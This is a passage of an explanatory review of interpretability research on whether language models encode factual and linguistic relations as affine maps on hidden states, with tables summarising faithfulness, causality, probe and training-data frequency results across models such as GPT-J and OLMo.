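where vec turns the table into a vector. The right-hand side does not contain 2 or 7, so ⟨3 5 0⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ is the same offset. Changing 1 to 5 in another position gives a different offset. The representation can therefore keep track of which item belongs where, which a plain sum of "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" cannot do.

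Zhang and McCoy first tested this on small recurrent networks they had trained to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. Vector arithmetic ranked the right sequence first in 99.2% of cases, with the inputs left among the candidates. They then fitted the filler-role formula to the networks' hidden states. When they replaced a hidden state with the formula's approximation, the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time.

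The natural-language test used 29,645 sentences of the form "the doctor will see the lawyer", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. It covered three sentence-embedding models and three language models, using the language models' hidden states at the full stop. The formula explained 90–94% of the variation in the sentence embeddings, but only 64–74% of the variation in the language models' hidden states. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. In all six models, offsets calculated from the fitted formula solved analogies at least as well as offsets between actual sentences.

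Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the language models use this structure. In a prompt such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the answer depends on the first subject. Researchers often study such cases by copying in a hidden state from a prompt with a different subject and observing how the answer changes. Zhang and McCoy instead used their formula to calculate the change to the hidden state. The effects of the two methods correlated above 0.999 across layers and positions in all three models.

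This is strong evidence for offsets in sentences with a fixed form, where only three words vary. But the offset replaces one word with another in the same position, and the theory does not imply that France and Paris differ in the same way as Japan and Tokyo. For such factual relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that a single offset from the subject's hidden state to the object's worked poorly.

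## How well do affine maps reproduce factual recall in language models?

An affine map can reproduce most of a language model's answers for some relations and almost none for others. Hernandez and colleagues (ICLR 2024) fitted a separate map to each of 47 relations in GPT-J. In almost half of the relations, the map gave the same answer as GPT-J for more than 60% of the subjects that GPT-J got right. The maps matched GPT-J 88% of the time on capital cities, but only 6% on the chief executives of companies. Later studies found a similar spread in newer models.

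### Fitting a map from the model's own derivatives

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" after an early or middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, which the output head decodes as "trumpet". If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, o is a function F(s). F covers everything the later layers do, including the attention steps that carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt.

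With Jᵢ for the Jacobian of F at one subject sᵢ, the first-order (Taylor) approximation is

F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) = Jᵢs + [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

This holds only for subjects close to sᵢ. To get one map for the whole relation, Hernandez and colleagues average over several subjects:

1. Pick eight subject-object pairs at random.
2. For each pair, write a prompt that gives the other seven as examples and ends just before the object.
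3. Run the model and record sᵢ, F(sᵢ) and Jᵢ.
4. Let W be the average of the Jᵢ, and b the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.
5. For a new subject, calculate βWs + b, where β is a scaling factor, and pass the result through the output head.

Hernandez and colleagues call their affine map a linear relational embedding (LRE), after Paccanaro and Hinton's method. An LRE's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which its top token matches the full model's. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines faithfulness as accuracy in predicting the object. Hernandez and colleagues test only facts that the model gets right, so the two definitions give the same score in their experiments.

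GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so W has almost 17 million entries. Eight examples are enough to estimate them because each example's Jacobian is a complete matrix of that size. For most relations, scores levelled off after about five examples. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that examples the model answers incorrectly work just as well for fitting as those it answers correctly.

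### Why the slope needs scaling

The averaged Jacobian W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues measured the true change along the line between pairs of subjects and compared it with the change W predicts. The true change was about 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals. They attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states inside the model, so a first-order approximation can get the size of a change wrong even when its direction is right.

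A curved function of one variable shows how local slopes can mislead. Let

F(s) = (s − 2) / (1 + |s − 2|)

which is steep near s = 2 and flattens out on both sides. Take s = 1 and s = 3 as the example subjects. F is −0.5 at the first and 0.5 at the second, and its slope is 0.25 at both, so W = 0.25 and b = −0.5. The fitted line rises by only 0.5 between the two subjects, while F rises by 1, because F climbs fastest in the middle, where there is no example. Setting β = 2 corrects the slope:

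| Subject s | F(s) | Ws + b | 2Ws + b | 2Ws + recalculated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (example) | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 (example) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 (new) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last two columns differ in how they treat b. Hernandez and colleagues scale W but leave b alone, which gives the right difference between the two examples but adds 0.5 to both predictions. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, recalculate b for the chosen β, so that the prediction becomes the average of

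F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Only the second term depends on the new subject s. If β is too small, the first term dominates and the map gives much the same output for every subject.

Faithfulness on real relations depends heavily on β. With β = 0, where the map ignores the subject and always returns b, faithfulness averaged 17% across relations in GPT-J. It averaged 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25, the value Hernandez and colleagues used for every relation in GPT-J.

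### Results for 47 relations

The dataset has about 11,000 facts: 26 factual relations, eight from common sense (such as the colour of a fruit), six linguistic and seven that reflect social biases (such as the gender associated with an occupation). GPT-J completed about half of the facts correctly, and Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps only on those. They repeated each test with 24 random sets of examples. These are some of the average scores for GPT-J, in percent:

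| Relation | Different objects in the dataset | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76 |
| Adjective to opposite | 95 | 69 |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 59 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14 |
| Person to father | 968 | 7 |
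| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6 |

The relation between opposites is symmetric, so no single offset can represent it exactly, but an affine map with a matrix reproduced 69% of the model's answers. The methods failed most clearly on companies' chief executives. GPT-J could name them for dozens of companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers at any layer. They suspect that when the answers are names of people or companies, there are too many possible answers for one layer to encode the relation linearly.

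These scores are based only on the first token of the object. The names of the 968 fathers begin with only 400 different tokens, and many university names begin with "University", so a map can match the model without identifying the right person or place. In 26 of the relations, though, every object has a different first token.

The results hardly depended on the prompt's wording. Four ways of asking for a capital scored between 84% and 87%. The maps also worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject, which suggests that the model encodes the information before the prompt mentions the relation. Relations that scored well in GPT-J tended to score well in GPT-2-XL (rank correlation 0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.71).

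### Simpler maps

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four alternatives, and it was the most faithful in all four groups of relations:

| Alternative | How it predicts o |
|---|---|
| Identity | Uses s itself |
| Offset only | Adds the average of o − s over the eight examples to s |
| Regression | Applies a linear map fitted to the eight pairs (s, o) |
| Early embedding | Applies an LRE to the subject's embedding before the first layer |

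The identity map does poorly, so the subject's hidden state is not already a prediction of the object. The offset also does poorly, so the matrix matters. But s and o come from different layers, and an offset might still work if their coordinates were better matched. The early embedding fails too, which indicates that a subject's name alone does not supply the fact in a form the map can use, so the first layers have to add it.

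Regression failed because, with only eight pairs, a standard regression returns a weighted mixture of the eight example objects and has little chance of producing a capital that isn't among them. The Jacobian isn't limited to those objects, because it is computed using the model's own weights.

Regression works with more data. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps to three quarters of the pairs in each of 28 relations and tested them on the rest, again using only facts that the model got right. Average faithfulness was 53–56% in versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Always giving the model's most common answer scored about 20%, so the maps use information about the individual subject.

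### Editing a fact by inverting the map

To check that a map does more than predict the model's answers, Hernandez and colleagues used it to edit hidden states. Let s and o belong to Miles Davis and the trumpet, and s′ and o′ to Cat Stevens and the guitar. If the same map fits both, subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

o′ − o ≈ βW(s′ − s), so s′ − s ≈ (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Adding this difference to the hidden state for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". In practice larger edits worked better, so the researchers left out the factor 1/β.

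The full inverse of W is also unusable. A matrix scales some directions much more than others, by factors called singular values, and its inverse divides by those factors. An error of 0.1 in a direction with a singular value of 0.01 therefore becomes an error of 10. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the largest singular values, between 17 and 243 of them depending on the relation. For the relation they plotted, edits became more successful as the number kept, called the rank, rose to about 256, then less successful as noisy directions were included.

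The causality score is the share of edits after which the first token of the new object becomes the model's top prediction. Its average over all relations was 81%, well above the average faithfulness of 59%:

| Relation | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88 | 99 |
| Athlete to sport | 76 | 94 |
| Landmark to country | 36 | 68 |
| Company to headquarters | 21 | 49 |
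| Company to chief executive | 6 | 31 |
| Star to constellation | 41 | 27 |

To get an upper bound, the researchers replaced the whole hidden state with that of the other subject, here Cat Stevens. For the relations they plotted, the calculated edits did about as well as this replacement in every layer. Inserting the final state o′ at the subject's position gave a different pattern, so the edits don't work merely by inserting the answer there.

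Faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84 across relations, partly because of how Hernandez and colleagues tuned the method. They chose β = 2.25 because it gave the best agreement between the two scores. With β = 1, the correlation was 0.58. They also chose the layer for each relation to maximise causality. When they maximised faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74.

High causality scores are good evidence that the model depends on the directions W picks out, but weaker evidence that its computation is affine. A Jacobian measures how the output responds to small changes in the hidden state, so an edit calculated from it should have some effect. The notable result is that one averaged matrix works for many subjects. The later layers still process the edited state and may complete a change that the edit only begins, which would help explain why some edits succeed even for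 chief executives.

### Why the maps fail in late layers

For athletes and their sports, an LRE worked well on hidden states from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and then its faithfulness fell steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the hidden state holds facts about the subject but is also used to predict the next token, which after "Lionel Messi" is "plays". In late layers, information about the next token may displace the facts about the subject.

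They tested this by removing the words for the relation, leaving lists such as "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". The next token is then the sport itself, so the two uses no longer conflict. Faithfulness kept rising in the late layers, as the explanation predicts.

Edits stop working at an earlier layer than predictions do. By the later layers, attention has already copied information about the original subject to other positions, and an edit at the subject's last token cannot change those copies.

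### The attribute lens

An LRE can also be used to read hidden states. Hernandez and colleagues apply a relation's map to any hidden state, pass the result through the output head, and look at the most likely tokens. They call this the attribute lens. For a sentence about Bill Bradley, a former US senator, the lens for sports gives a high score to basketball, which he played, and the lens for universities gives a high score to Princeton, where he studied.

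To test the lens, they wrote prompts that bait GPT-J into a false answer. One kind states twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time. The other states the falsehood once and adds an instruction to repeat it exactly. Without the bait, GPT-J would have answered correctly. The researchers applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, here "England", in 11,891 prompts of each kind:

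| Prompt | Method | Correct answer first (%) | Correct answer in top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | Model's output | 2 | 41 |
| Repeated falsehood | Attribute lens | 54 | 71 |
| Instruction to repeat | Model's output | 3 | 25 |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63 | 78 |

The hidden state for "England" therefore often still encodes London when the model answers Oslo. The result is less informative about whether a lens could detect falsehoods in general, because the researchers prompted GPT-J to copy a statement and already knew which relation to examine and that the model could answer correctly.

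### Maps without the bias term

Eric Xia and Jugal Kalita separated the contributions of W and b in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*. They turned the word pairs of BATS into prompts for GPT-J and compared the affine map with Ws alone. Without b, the factor β makes no difference, because the model normalises the length of a vector before the output head reads it. These are the average faithfulness scores, in percent:

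| Relations | Affine map, βWs + b | Matrix only, Ws |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 95 | 90 |
| Other relations | 61 | 40 |

The matrix alone is therefore almost enough to produce word forms such as plurals. It also produced irregular forms, such as "children" for "child" and "women" for "woman". Adding b to s without the matrix failed on these relations but did much better on facts and word meanings.

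Word forms with prefixes are the exceptions among word forms, because they depended more on b. Their objects often share a first token. For example, the words formed with "over-" have only four different first tokens. The constant vector b can supply a token that most answers share, which a purely linear map would have to compute from each subject.

First-token scoring is a particular problem for suffixes, because it counts a stem as a match whenever the model splits the word after the stem. For nouns ending in "-ness", the matrix's top prediction was the correct noun in 7 cases, only the stem in 35 and something else in 6. But for plurals, all 42 predictions that Xia and Kalita counted were correct.

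Xia and Kalita found a similar contrast in Llama-7b. On plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the affine map 68%. On the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19% and the affine map 70%. Adding b to s without a matrix scored 45% on colours. They did not edit any hidden states, so these results concern only prediction.

### Newer models

Rohweder and colleagues fitted LREs to OLMo-3-7B, released in 2025, and to six other models, including Qwen3.8 27B. They used the 28 relations from the same dataset whose subjects are named people, places or things. The extremes in OLMo were the same as in GPT-J, but several relations in between scored much higher:

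| Relation | GPT-J (%) | OLMo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88 | 88 |
| Person to native language | 65 | 92 |
| Musician to instrument | 59 | 89 |
| Landmark to country | 36 | 80 |
| Company to headquarters | 21 | 54 |
| Country to currency | 58 | 40 |
| Person to father | 7 | 7 |
| Company to chief executive | 6 | 5 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β separately for each relation, using the same subjects they scored on, which favours the newer model. They also included facts that OLMo got wrong, since the map only has to match the model's answer.

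The score for capitals is based on fewer than ten countries. Rohweder and colleagues ran a further test, with one fixed layer and β = 3, on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo gave the correct capital for all 22, but the affine map did so for only 12. The map's wrong outputs included the country's own name and, for Morocco, "Paris".

Tokenization was a problem here too. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo gave the university as just "University". The map at first scored 100% on two relations about the years of US presidents, because the tokenizer puts a separate space before a number and both the model and the map had predicted that space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

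### Low scores and high scores

An affine map may exist even when an LRE scores poorly, because the Jacobian method may miss it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared LREs with affine classifiers trained on thousands of sentences to reproduce a model's answers about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity or truth. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers matched the model's answers with F1 scores from 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The LREs came close only for truth, and their results depended heavily on the layer and β. The comparison is not quite fair, since the two methods needed different prompts and the classifiers chose from at most 20 answers.

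Ravfogel and colleagues also trained affine maps on many examples, in five models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Their maps go from the subject's hidden state to the vector that the output head uses for the correct answer, so the scores measure accuracy, not faithfulness. On facts from Wikipedia that the models could recall, the maps ranked the correct first token highest in the whole vocabulary in 53–55% of cases for subjects outside the training data. Always giving the most common answer was correct in 14–18% of cases. This is evidence that the facts can be read linearly from hidden states, but not that the models read them that way.

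Similarly, a high score does not show that the model computes the relation with an affine map. In the one-dimensional example, the line with β = 2 and a recalculated b matches F exactly at both example subjects, although F is curved everywhere between them. A transformer could likewise reach its answer through many non-linear steps whose combined effect is close to affine for the subjects that researchers test. Faithfulness is also a coarse measure, because many different vectors decode to the same top token. A map can match the model's answer every time and still predict a quite different final hidden state and quite different probabilities for the other tokens.

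## Do the fitted maps capture relations or broader properties?

Many fitted maps capture a broad property of the subject, such as its country, more than they capture a specific relation. For example, a map fitted to landmarks and their countries also works for languages and the countries where people speak them. The evidence is less clear when two relations give different answers about the same subject. For a country's capital and its largest city, the two matrices are partly interchangeable, and the constant vector b largely determines which city the map returns.

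### Applying one relation's map to another

Miranda Anna Christ, Adrián Csiszárik and two colleagues tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and counted how often it gave the correct object for that other relation. The landmark map should fail on languages if it encodes "is a landmark in", but work on both landmarks and languages if it extracts "which country" from any hidden state.

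The experiments started with GPT-J and the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues had collected. Most maps did best on their own relation, but in several cases a map scored above 70% on a different relation. A map's success on another relation did not always reflect a shared meaning. For example, the map from a word to its first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

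Since the original relations overlap little in meaning, Christ and colleagues built a larger set of 79 with deliberate overlaps. The maps then fell into groups that worked on each other's subjects:

| What the group shares | Examples |
|---|---|
| Country | Landmark to country, language to country |
| Gender | Occupation to gender, university degree to gender |
| Opposites | Adjective to opposite, noun to opposite |
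| Answer contained in the subject | Theorem to mathematician, computer chip to manufacturer |

Maps from groups with nothing in common scored zero on each other's relations. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed similar groups.

The researchers had guessed the groups in advance, and some guesses were wrong. The gender relations split into one group for roles, such as occupations, and another for people's names. Maps for relations about age, such as sheep to lamb and occupation to typical age, did not work on each other's relations at all. A common theme is therefore not enough to make maps interchangeable. The group of opposites also fits the property explanation less well than the other groups, because "opposite of" is an operation on a word rather than a property that several words share.

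Some of the high scores are weaker evidence of broader properties than they seem. The maps for the gender associated with occupations, degrees and personal characteristics scored about 65% on each other's subjects, but these relations have only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time. Relations can also have the same answers by coincidence. Rohweder and colleagues found that the capital is also the largest city in nine of the 18 countries that the dataset lists for both relations. A perfect map for capitals would therefore get half of these countries' largest cities right without capturing any broader property.

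### Storing 47 maps in one small network

Each of GPT-J's matrices has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 of them hold about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single tensor network, a set of small tables of weights that all the relations share. The simpler of their two designs works in four steps, shown here with sizes from the range they tried:

1. A shared matrix reduces the subject's 4,096 numbers to 100.
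2. A second shared matrix reduces an embedding of the relation to eight numbers.
3. These eight numbers set the proportions in which to mix eight small matrices, each 100 × 100. The mixture transforms the subject's 100 numbers.
4. A third shared matrix expands the result to 4,096 numbers for the output head.

This network has about 930,000 parameters. Networks with under a million parameters reproduced the facts better than low-rank maps trained separately for each relation. Sharing parameters across relations has an advantage at this size, because a million parameters split among 47 separate maps allow each a rank of only 2.

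The comparison measures how well the maps fit facts used in training, so it shows that the maps can be compressed but not that they generalise. It is also only indirect evidence for shared properties, because the maps for the 47 original relations compress well even though those relations overlap little in meaning. Those maps must have some other structure in common.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues, because Christ and colleagues score against the correct answer rather than the model's own, and train the tensor networks on correct answers instead of averaging Jacobians. When Christ and colleagues ran the Jacobian method, it averaged 41% on the 47 relations, close to what Hernandez and colleagues got without the scaling factor β. Christ and colleagues do not mention β in their description of the method.

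### New subjects and new relations

To test generalisation, Christ and colleagues trained a tensor network on some of the facts in each of the 79 relations and tested it on the remaining subjects. It averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. It beat that guess in 49 relations, tied in eight and did worse in 22.

They then held out whole relations, giving the network only an embedding of the new relation. The network did better than always guessing the most common answer in 15 of 20 relations, but it succeeded only when the new relation was so close to one from training that their maps were interchangeable. This would be expected if the network had learned a set of properties and could only choose among them.

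Arithmetic gave a very different result. The researchers used 50 operations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", trained the network on about three quarters of them, and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy averaged 96% over three runs. These maps must be specific to the relation, since 13 has to lead to 19 under "plus 6" and to 10 under "minus 3". When random vectors replaced the relation embeddings, the network could still memorise its training examples, but its accuracy on held-out pairs fell sharply, so it had relied on regularities among the operations' embeddings. Ordinary relations such as "founded by" and "capital of" do not form such an orderly series.

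### One direction for each object

A map fitted to a relation can also run backwards, from an object to the subjects that have it. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, calculate

v = W†(o − b)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps its 192 strongest directions. They average v over several examples of the object and scale it to length 1. For cities and countries, this gives one direction for France, one for China and so on. To classify a new city, they take the dot product of its hidden state with each direction and choose the country with the highest value.

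Because they no longer needed the map to predict the next token, they could take o from a middle layer and average it over all the tokens in the object's name. They compared the result with two ordinary probes. One was a linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained on the subjects' hidden states, and the other used the average hidden state of the subjects that share an object. The scores, in percent, were:

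| Method | Llama2-7b, accuracy | Llama2-7b, edits | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 81 | 78 | 81 | 84 |
| Inverted map, final layer and first token only | 74 | 78 | 78 | 86 |
| Linear classifier | 73 | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Average hidden state | 70 | 55 | 73 | 56 |

To change London's country from England to France, for example, Chanin and colleagues subtract the direction for England from London's hidden state in every layer and add the direction for France. They count the edit as a success if the model then assigns France a higher probability than England. This test is easier to pass than the one by Hernandez and colleagues, in which the new object had to become the top prediction.

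The inverted map's advantage over the linear classifier in edits was statistically significant in both models, but its advantage in accuracy was significant only in Llama2-7b. In GPT-J, the classifier was more accurate in two of the five random splits when every fact counted equally. The map's directions are probably better for changing the answer because the map comes from the model's own derivatives, whereas a classifier can learn anything that correlates with being in France.

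Chanin and colleagues also fitted maps to a single example. Accuracy was 69% if the example had a different object from the one they were looking for, but only 31% if it had the same object. They could not explain this, but the formula suggests a reason. With one example (s₁, o₁) and Jacobian J, W is J and b is o₁ − Js₁. So for any object o,

v = W†(o − o₁) + W†Js₁

If o is o₁, the first term vanishes, leaving the example's own hidden state with its weaker directions removed. That state still contains much that is unrelated to the object. If o is a different object, the first term adds the contrast between o and o₁ that a classifier needs.

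Each direction stands for a property of the subject, such as being located in France. Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because a direction for Paris could not be tested on a second country. Their results therefore cover the relations that are easiest to see as properties. They did not check whether the direction for French cities also picks out French food or French people, which would show how broad the property is.

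### Matching the model's whole answer distribution

Most of these tests use only the model's top answer. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition, under which a model represents a question linearly if an affine map takes its representation of a text to its representation of the text followed by the question, at least within some subspace. They prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have this property or none do.

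The affine classifiers that Valer and colleagues compared with LREs test a version of this definition, for questions with a fixed set of answers. Each classifier, or probe, calculates a score w_y · h + b_y for each answer y from the hidden state h of the sentence alone, and turns the scores into probabilities q(y). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the probabilities p(y) that the model gives when it also sees the question:

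Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives "past" 60%, "present" 30% and "future" 10%, while the probe gives 90%, 5% and 5%. Both give "past" the highest probability, but the divergence is 0.36.

As a control, Valer and colleagues trained the same probe after shuffling the hidden states among the sentences, much as others had shuffled word pairs to check analogies. These are the results for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with F1 again measuring agreement with the model's top answers:

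| Question about the sentence | F1 | F1, shuffled | Divergence | Divergence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language is it in? | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Which tense is it in? | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Is it fact or opinion? | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Is it true? | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the probe still predicted most of the top answers about tense, but its divergence was 0.23, compared with 0.02 in Llama. Gemma's probabilities were more extreme, which makes them harder to match. The two models named the tense about equally well, so ability does not explain the difference. For the language of a sentence, F1 in Gemma was only 0.62 and divergence was 2.19. For fact and opinion, Gemma gave almost the same probabilities for every sentence, so the probe had little to predict.

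The probes detected language and tense from early layers, but detected truth best from the middle layers of both models. Rephrasing the question had modest effects in Llama. Asking the language question in Italian lowered F1 from 0.98 to 0.90, and replacing "true or false" with "valid or invalid" or "yes or no" made little difference. Gemma was more sensitive, with F1 for language falling to 0.51 when the question was asked in either Italian or Spanish. For questions about truth, the wording affected Gemma's early layers much more than its middle ones.

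Each wording had its own set of answer words and therefore its own probe. The results show that a probe can work for each wording, but not that the same probe works for all of them. Every question also concerned a property of the sentence, with two to 20 possible answers. The experiments therefore support the claim that properties are linearly accessible, but they did not test whether a map can tell similar relations apart.

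### Which part of the map carries the relation?

Rohweder and colleagues tested that more directly, by exchanging parts of maps instead of whole maps. They used pairs of relations with the same subjects and combined the matrix W from one relation with the constant b from the other. For countries, they chose 22 whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B knew both. The numbers of correct answers were:

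| Relation that supplies b | Subjects | Own W | W from the paired relation | W from "is known for" | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the matrix for largest cities and the constant for capitals, the map still named 12 capitals. The constant alone named none, so it does not contain the answers. A simplified example shows how the two parts could combine. Suppose the output head turns each part into these scores for Australia:

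| City | From Ws | From b for capitals | From b for largest cities | Total, capital | Total, largest city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 2 | 0 | **5** | 3 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | **5** |
| Ottawa | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Toronto | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The matrix raises the scores of all Australian cities, and the constant raises those of all capitals or all largest cities. Only the combination singles out Canberra or Sydney. On this account, the matrix extracts a broad property and the constant narrows it to the relation. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) reports a compatible result. Some of a model's hidden states at the last token of a prompt express only the relation and still work when transplanted into prompts about other subjects.

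However, the matrix for a country's cities carries some information about the kind of answer required, as well as about the country. A matrix from the neutral prompt "is known for" worked almost as well as the original for athletes, but it lost five of the 12 capitals and eight of the 12 largest cities. A matrix from a prompt about currencies lost about as many.

These samples are small, and the maps were right for only about half of the countries to begin with. Fathers and mothers would make a better test, because the dataset lists both for 748 people and the answers are of the same kind, so the constant could not separate them by favouring one type of word. But the maps for these two relations match the model only 7% of the time, so there are almost no correct answers for a swap to preserve.

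## Why are some relations close to affine and others not?

Affine maps tend to work well when the subject and object often appear together in the training text, and when a model readily associates the answer with the subject before anyone asks for it. They work worst for relations with hundreds of nearly unique answers, such as a person's father. These factors overlap, and most of the evidence is correlational, so the cause is still unclear.

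The differences between relations also appear under a measure other than Hernandez and colleagues' faithfulness score. Lu and colleagues used a cosine-based measure of linearity, which correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 across 28 relations in four models. They warn that faithfulness can be too high when the model and the map both keep giving the same default token.

### Facts that appear often in training

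Jack Merullo, Noah Smith and two colleagues compared the maps with the training data in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They used 25 of the factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues. For OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, whose training data are public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. They fitted LREs at eight points in training, the first after 41 billion tokens. For GPT-J, they counted documents in the full training set.

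They mainly used the causality score, because a model early in training often gives every subject the same answer, which makes faithfulness misleadingly high. Their version of the causality score is more lenient than the original. Only a separate "hard" score requires the new object to become the top prediction.

The average number of times a relation's subject-object pairs co-occurred correlated with causality at 0.82. The correlation was weaker for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held regardless of when in training a relation reached that level, so the length of training doesn't explain it. The threshold was highest for the smallest model, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

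A model can also recall facts even when the affine map for their relation is poor. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the map's causality was 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only 21 times on average. For eight common-sense relations, the correlation with frequency was lower, at 0.42. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure of how often text states such facts, since few sentences that define a historian contain the exact phrase "researching history".

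### Estimating what a model has read

If frequent facts have better maps, the quality of a map should reveal something about training data that a developer has not published. Merullo, Smith and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to estimate counts from LRE scores in one model, then applied it to the other. These are the shares of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count, in percent:

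| Information used | Object count, GPT-J | Object count, OLMo | Pair count, GPT-J | Pair count, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE scores | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| Model's probabilities and accuracy | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
| Always the average count | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

The LRE scores improved estimates of training-data counts most for objects in GPT-J. For subject-object pairs in OLMo, the estimates were no better than always guessing the average, because most pair counts are close to it. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

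None of this shows that frequency causes a relation to become affine. Testing that would require retraining models on altered data, which Merullo, Smith and colleagues considered too expensive. Frequent pairs also differ from rare ones in other ways. Countries and capitals, for example, have well-known names and few possible answers.

The correlation was also weaker in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder and colleagues compared document counts from its training data with faithfulness and found rank correlations of 0.46 for co-occurrence, 0.57 for the object alone and 0.14 for the subject alone. They used a different score and matched only exact names, so this doesn't contradict the earlier correlation of 0.82, but it shows that 0.82 doesn't hold in general.

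Comparing facts within one relation removes some of the differences other than frequency. In their test on 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, the affine map gave 12 correct answers. It was right for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 they added, which are rarer in text. The sample is small, but the result fits the frequency explanation.

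### Predicting the score without the relation

In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital, with a few relations outside this range. Rohweder and colleagues argue that the difference lies mainly in what the subject's hidden state already makes available. They tested this with an "entity lens", which never sees the relation:

1. Take eight reference entities of the same type as the subject, such as countries, and put each into the prompt "… is known for".
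2. For each one, record the hidden state sᵢ in layer 17 and calculate the Jacobian Jᵢ from that state to the final hidden state.
3. For a new subject with hidden state s, average Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the eight references and pass the result through the output head.
4. Find the rank of the token that the model gives when a prompt does ask for the relation.

These are some of the results:

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness (%) | Median rank of the answer under the lens |
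|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 1.3 | 89 | 3 |
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 88 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 63.6 | 95 | 17 |
| Landmark to country | 9.2 | 80 | 49 |
| Landmark to continent | 189.4 | 92 | 270 |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 7 | 5,100 |
| Person to university | 1.3 | 59 | 24,000 |
| Company to chief executive | 1.0 | 5 | 32,000 |

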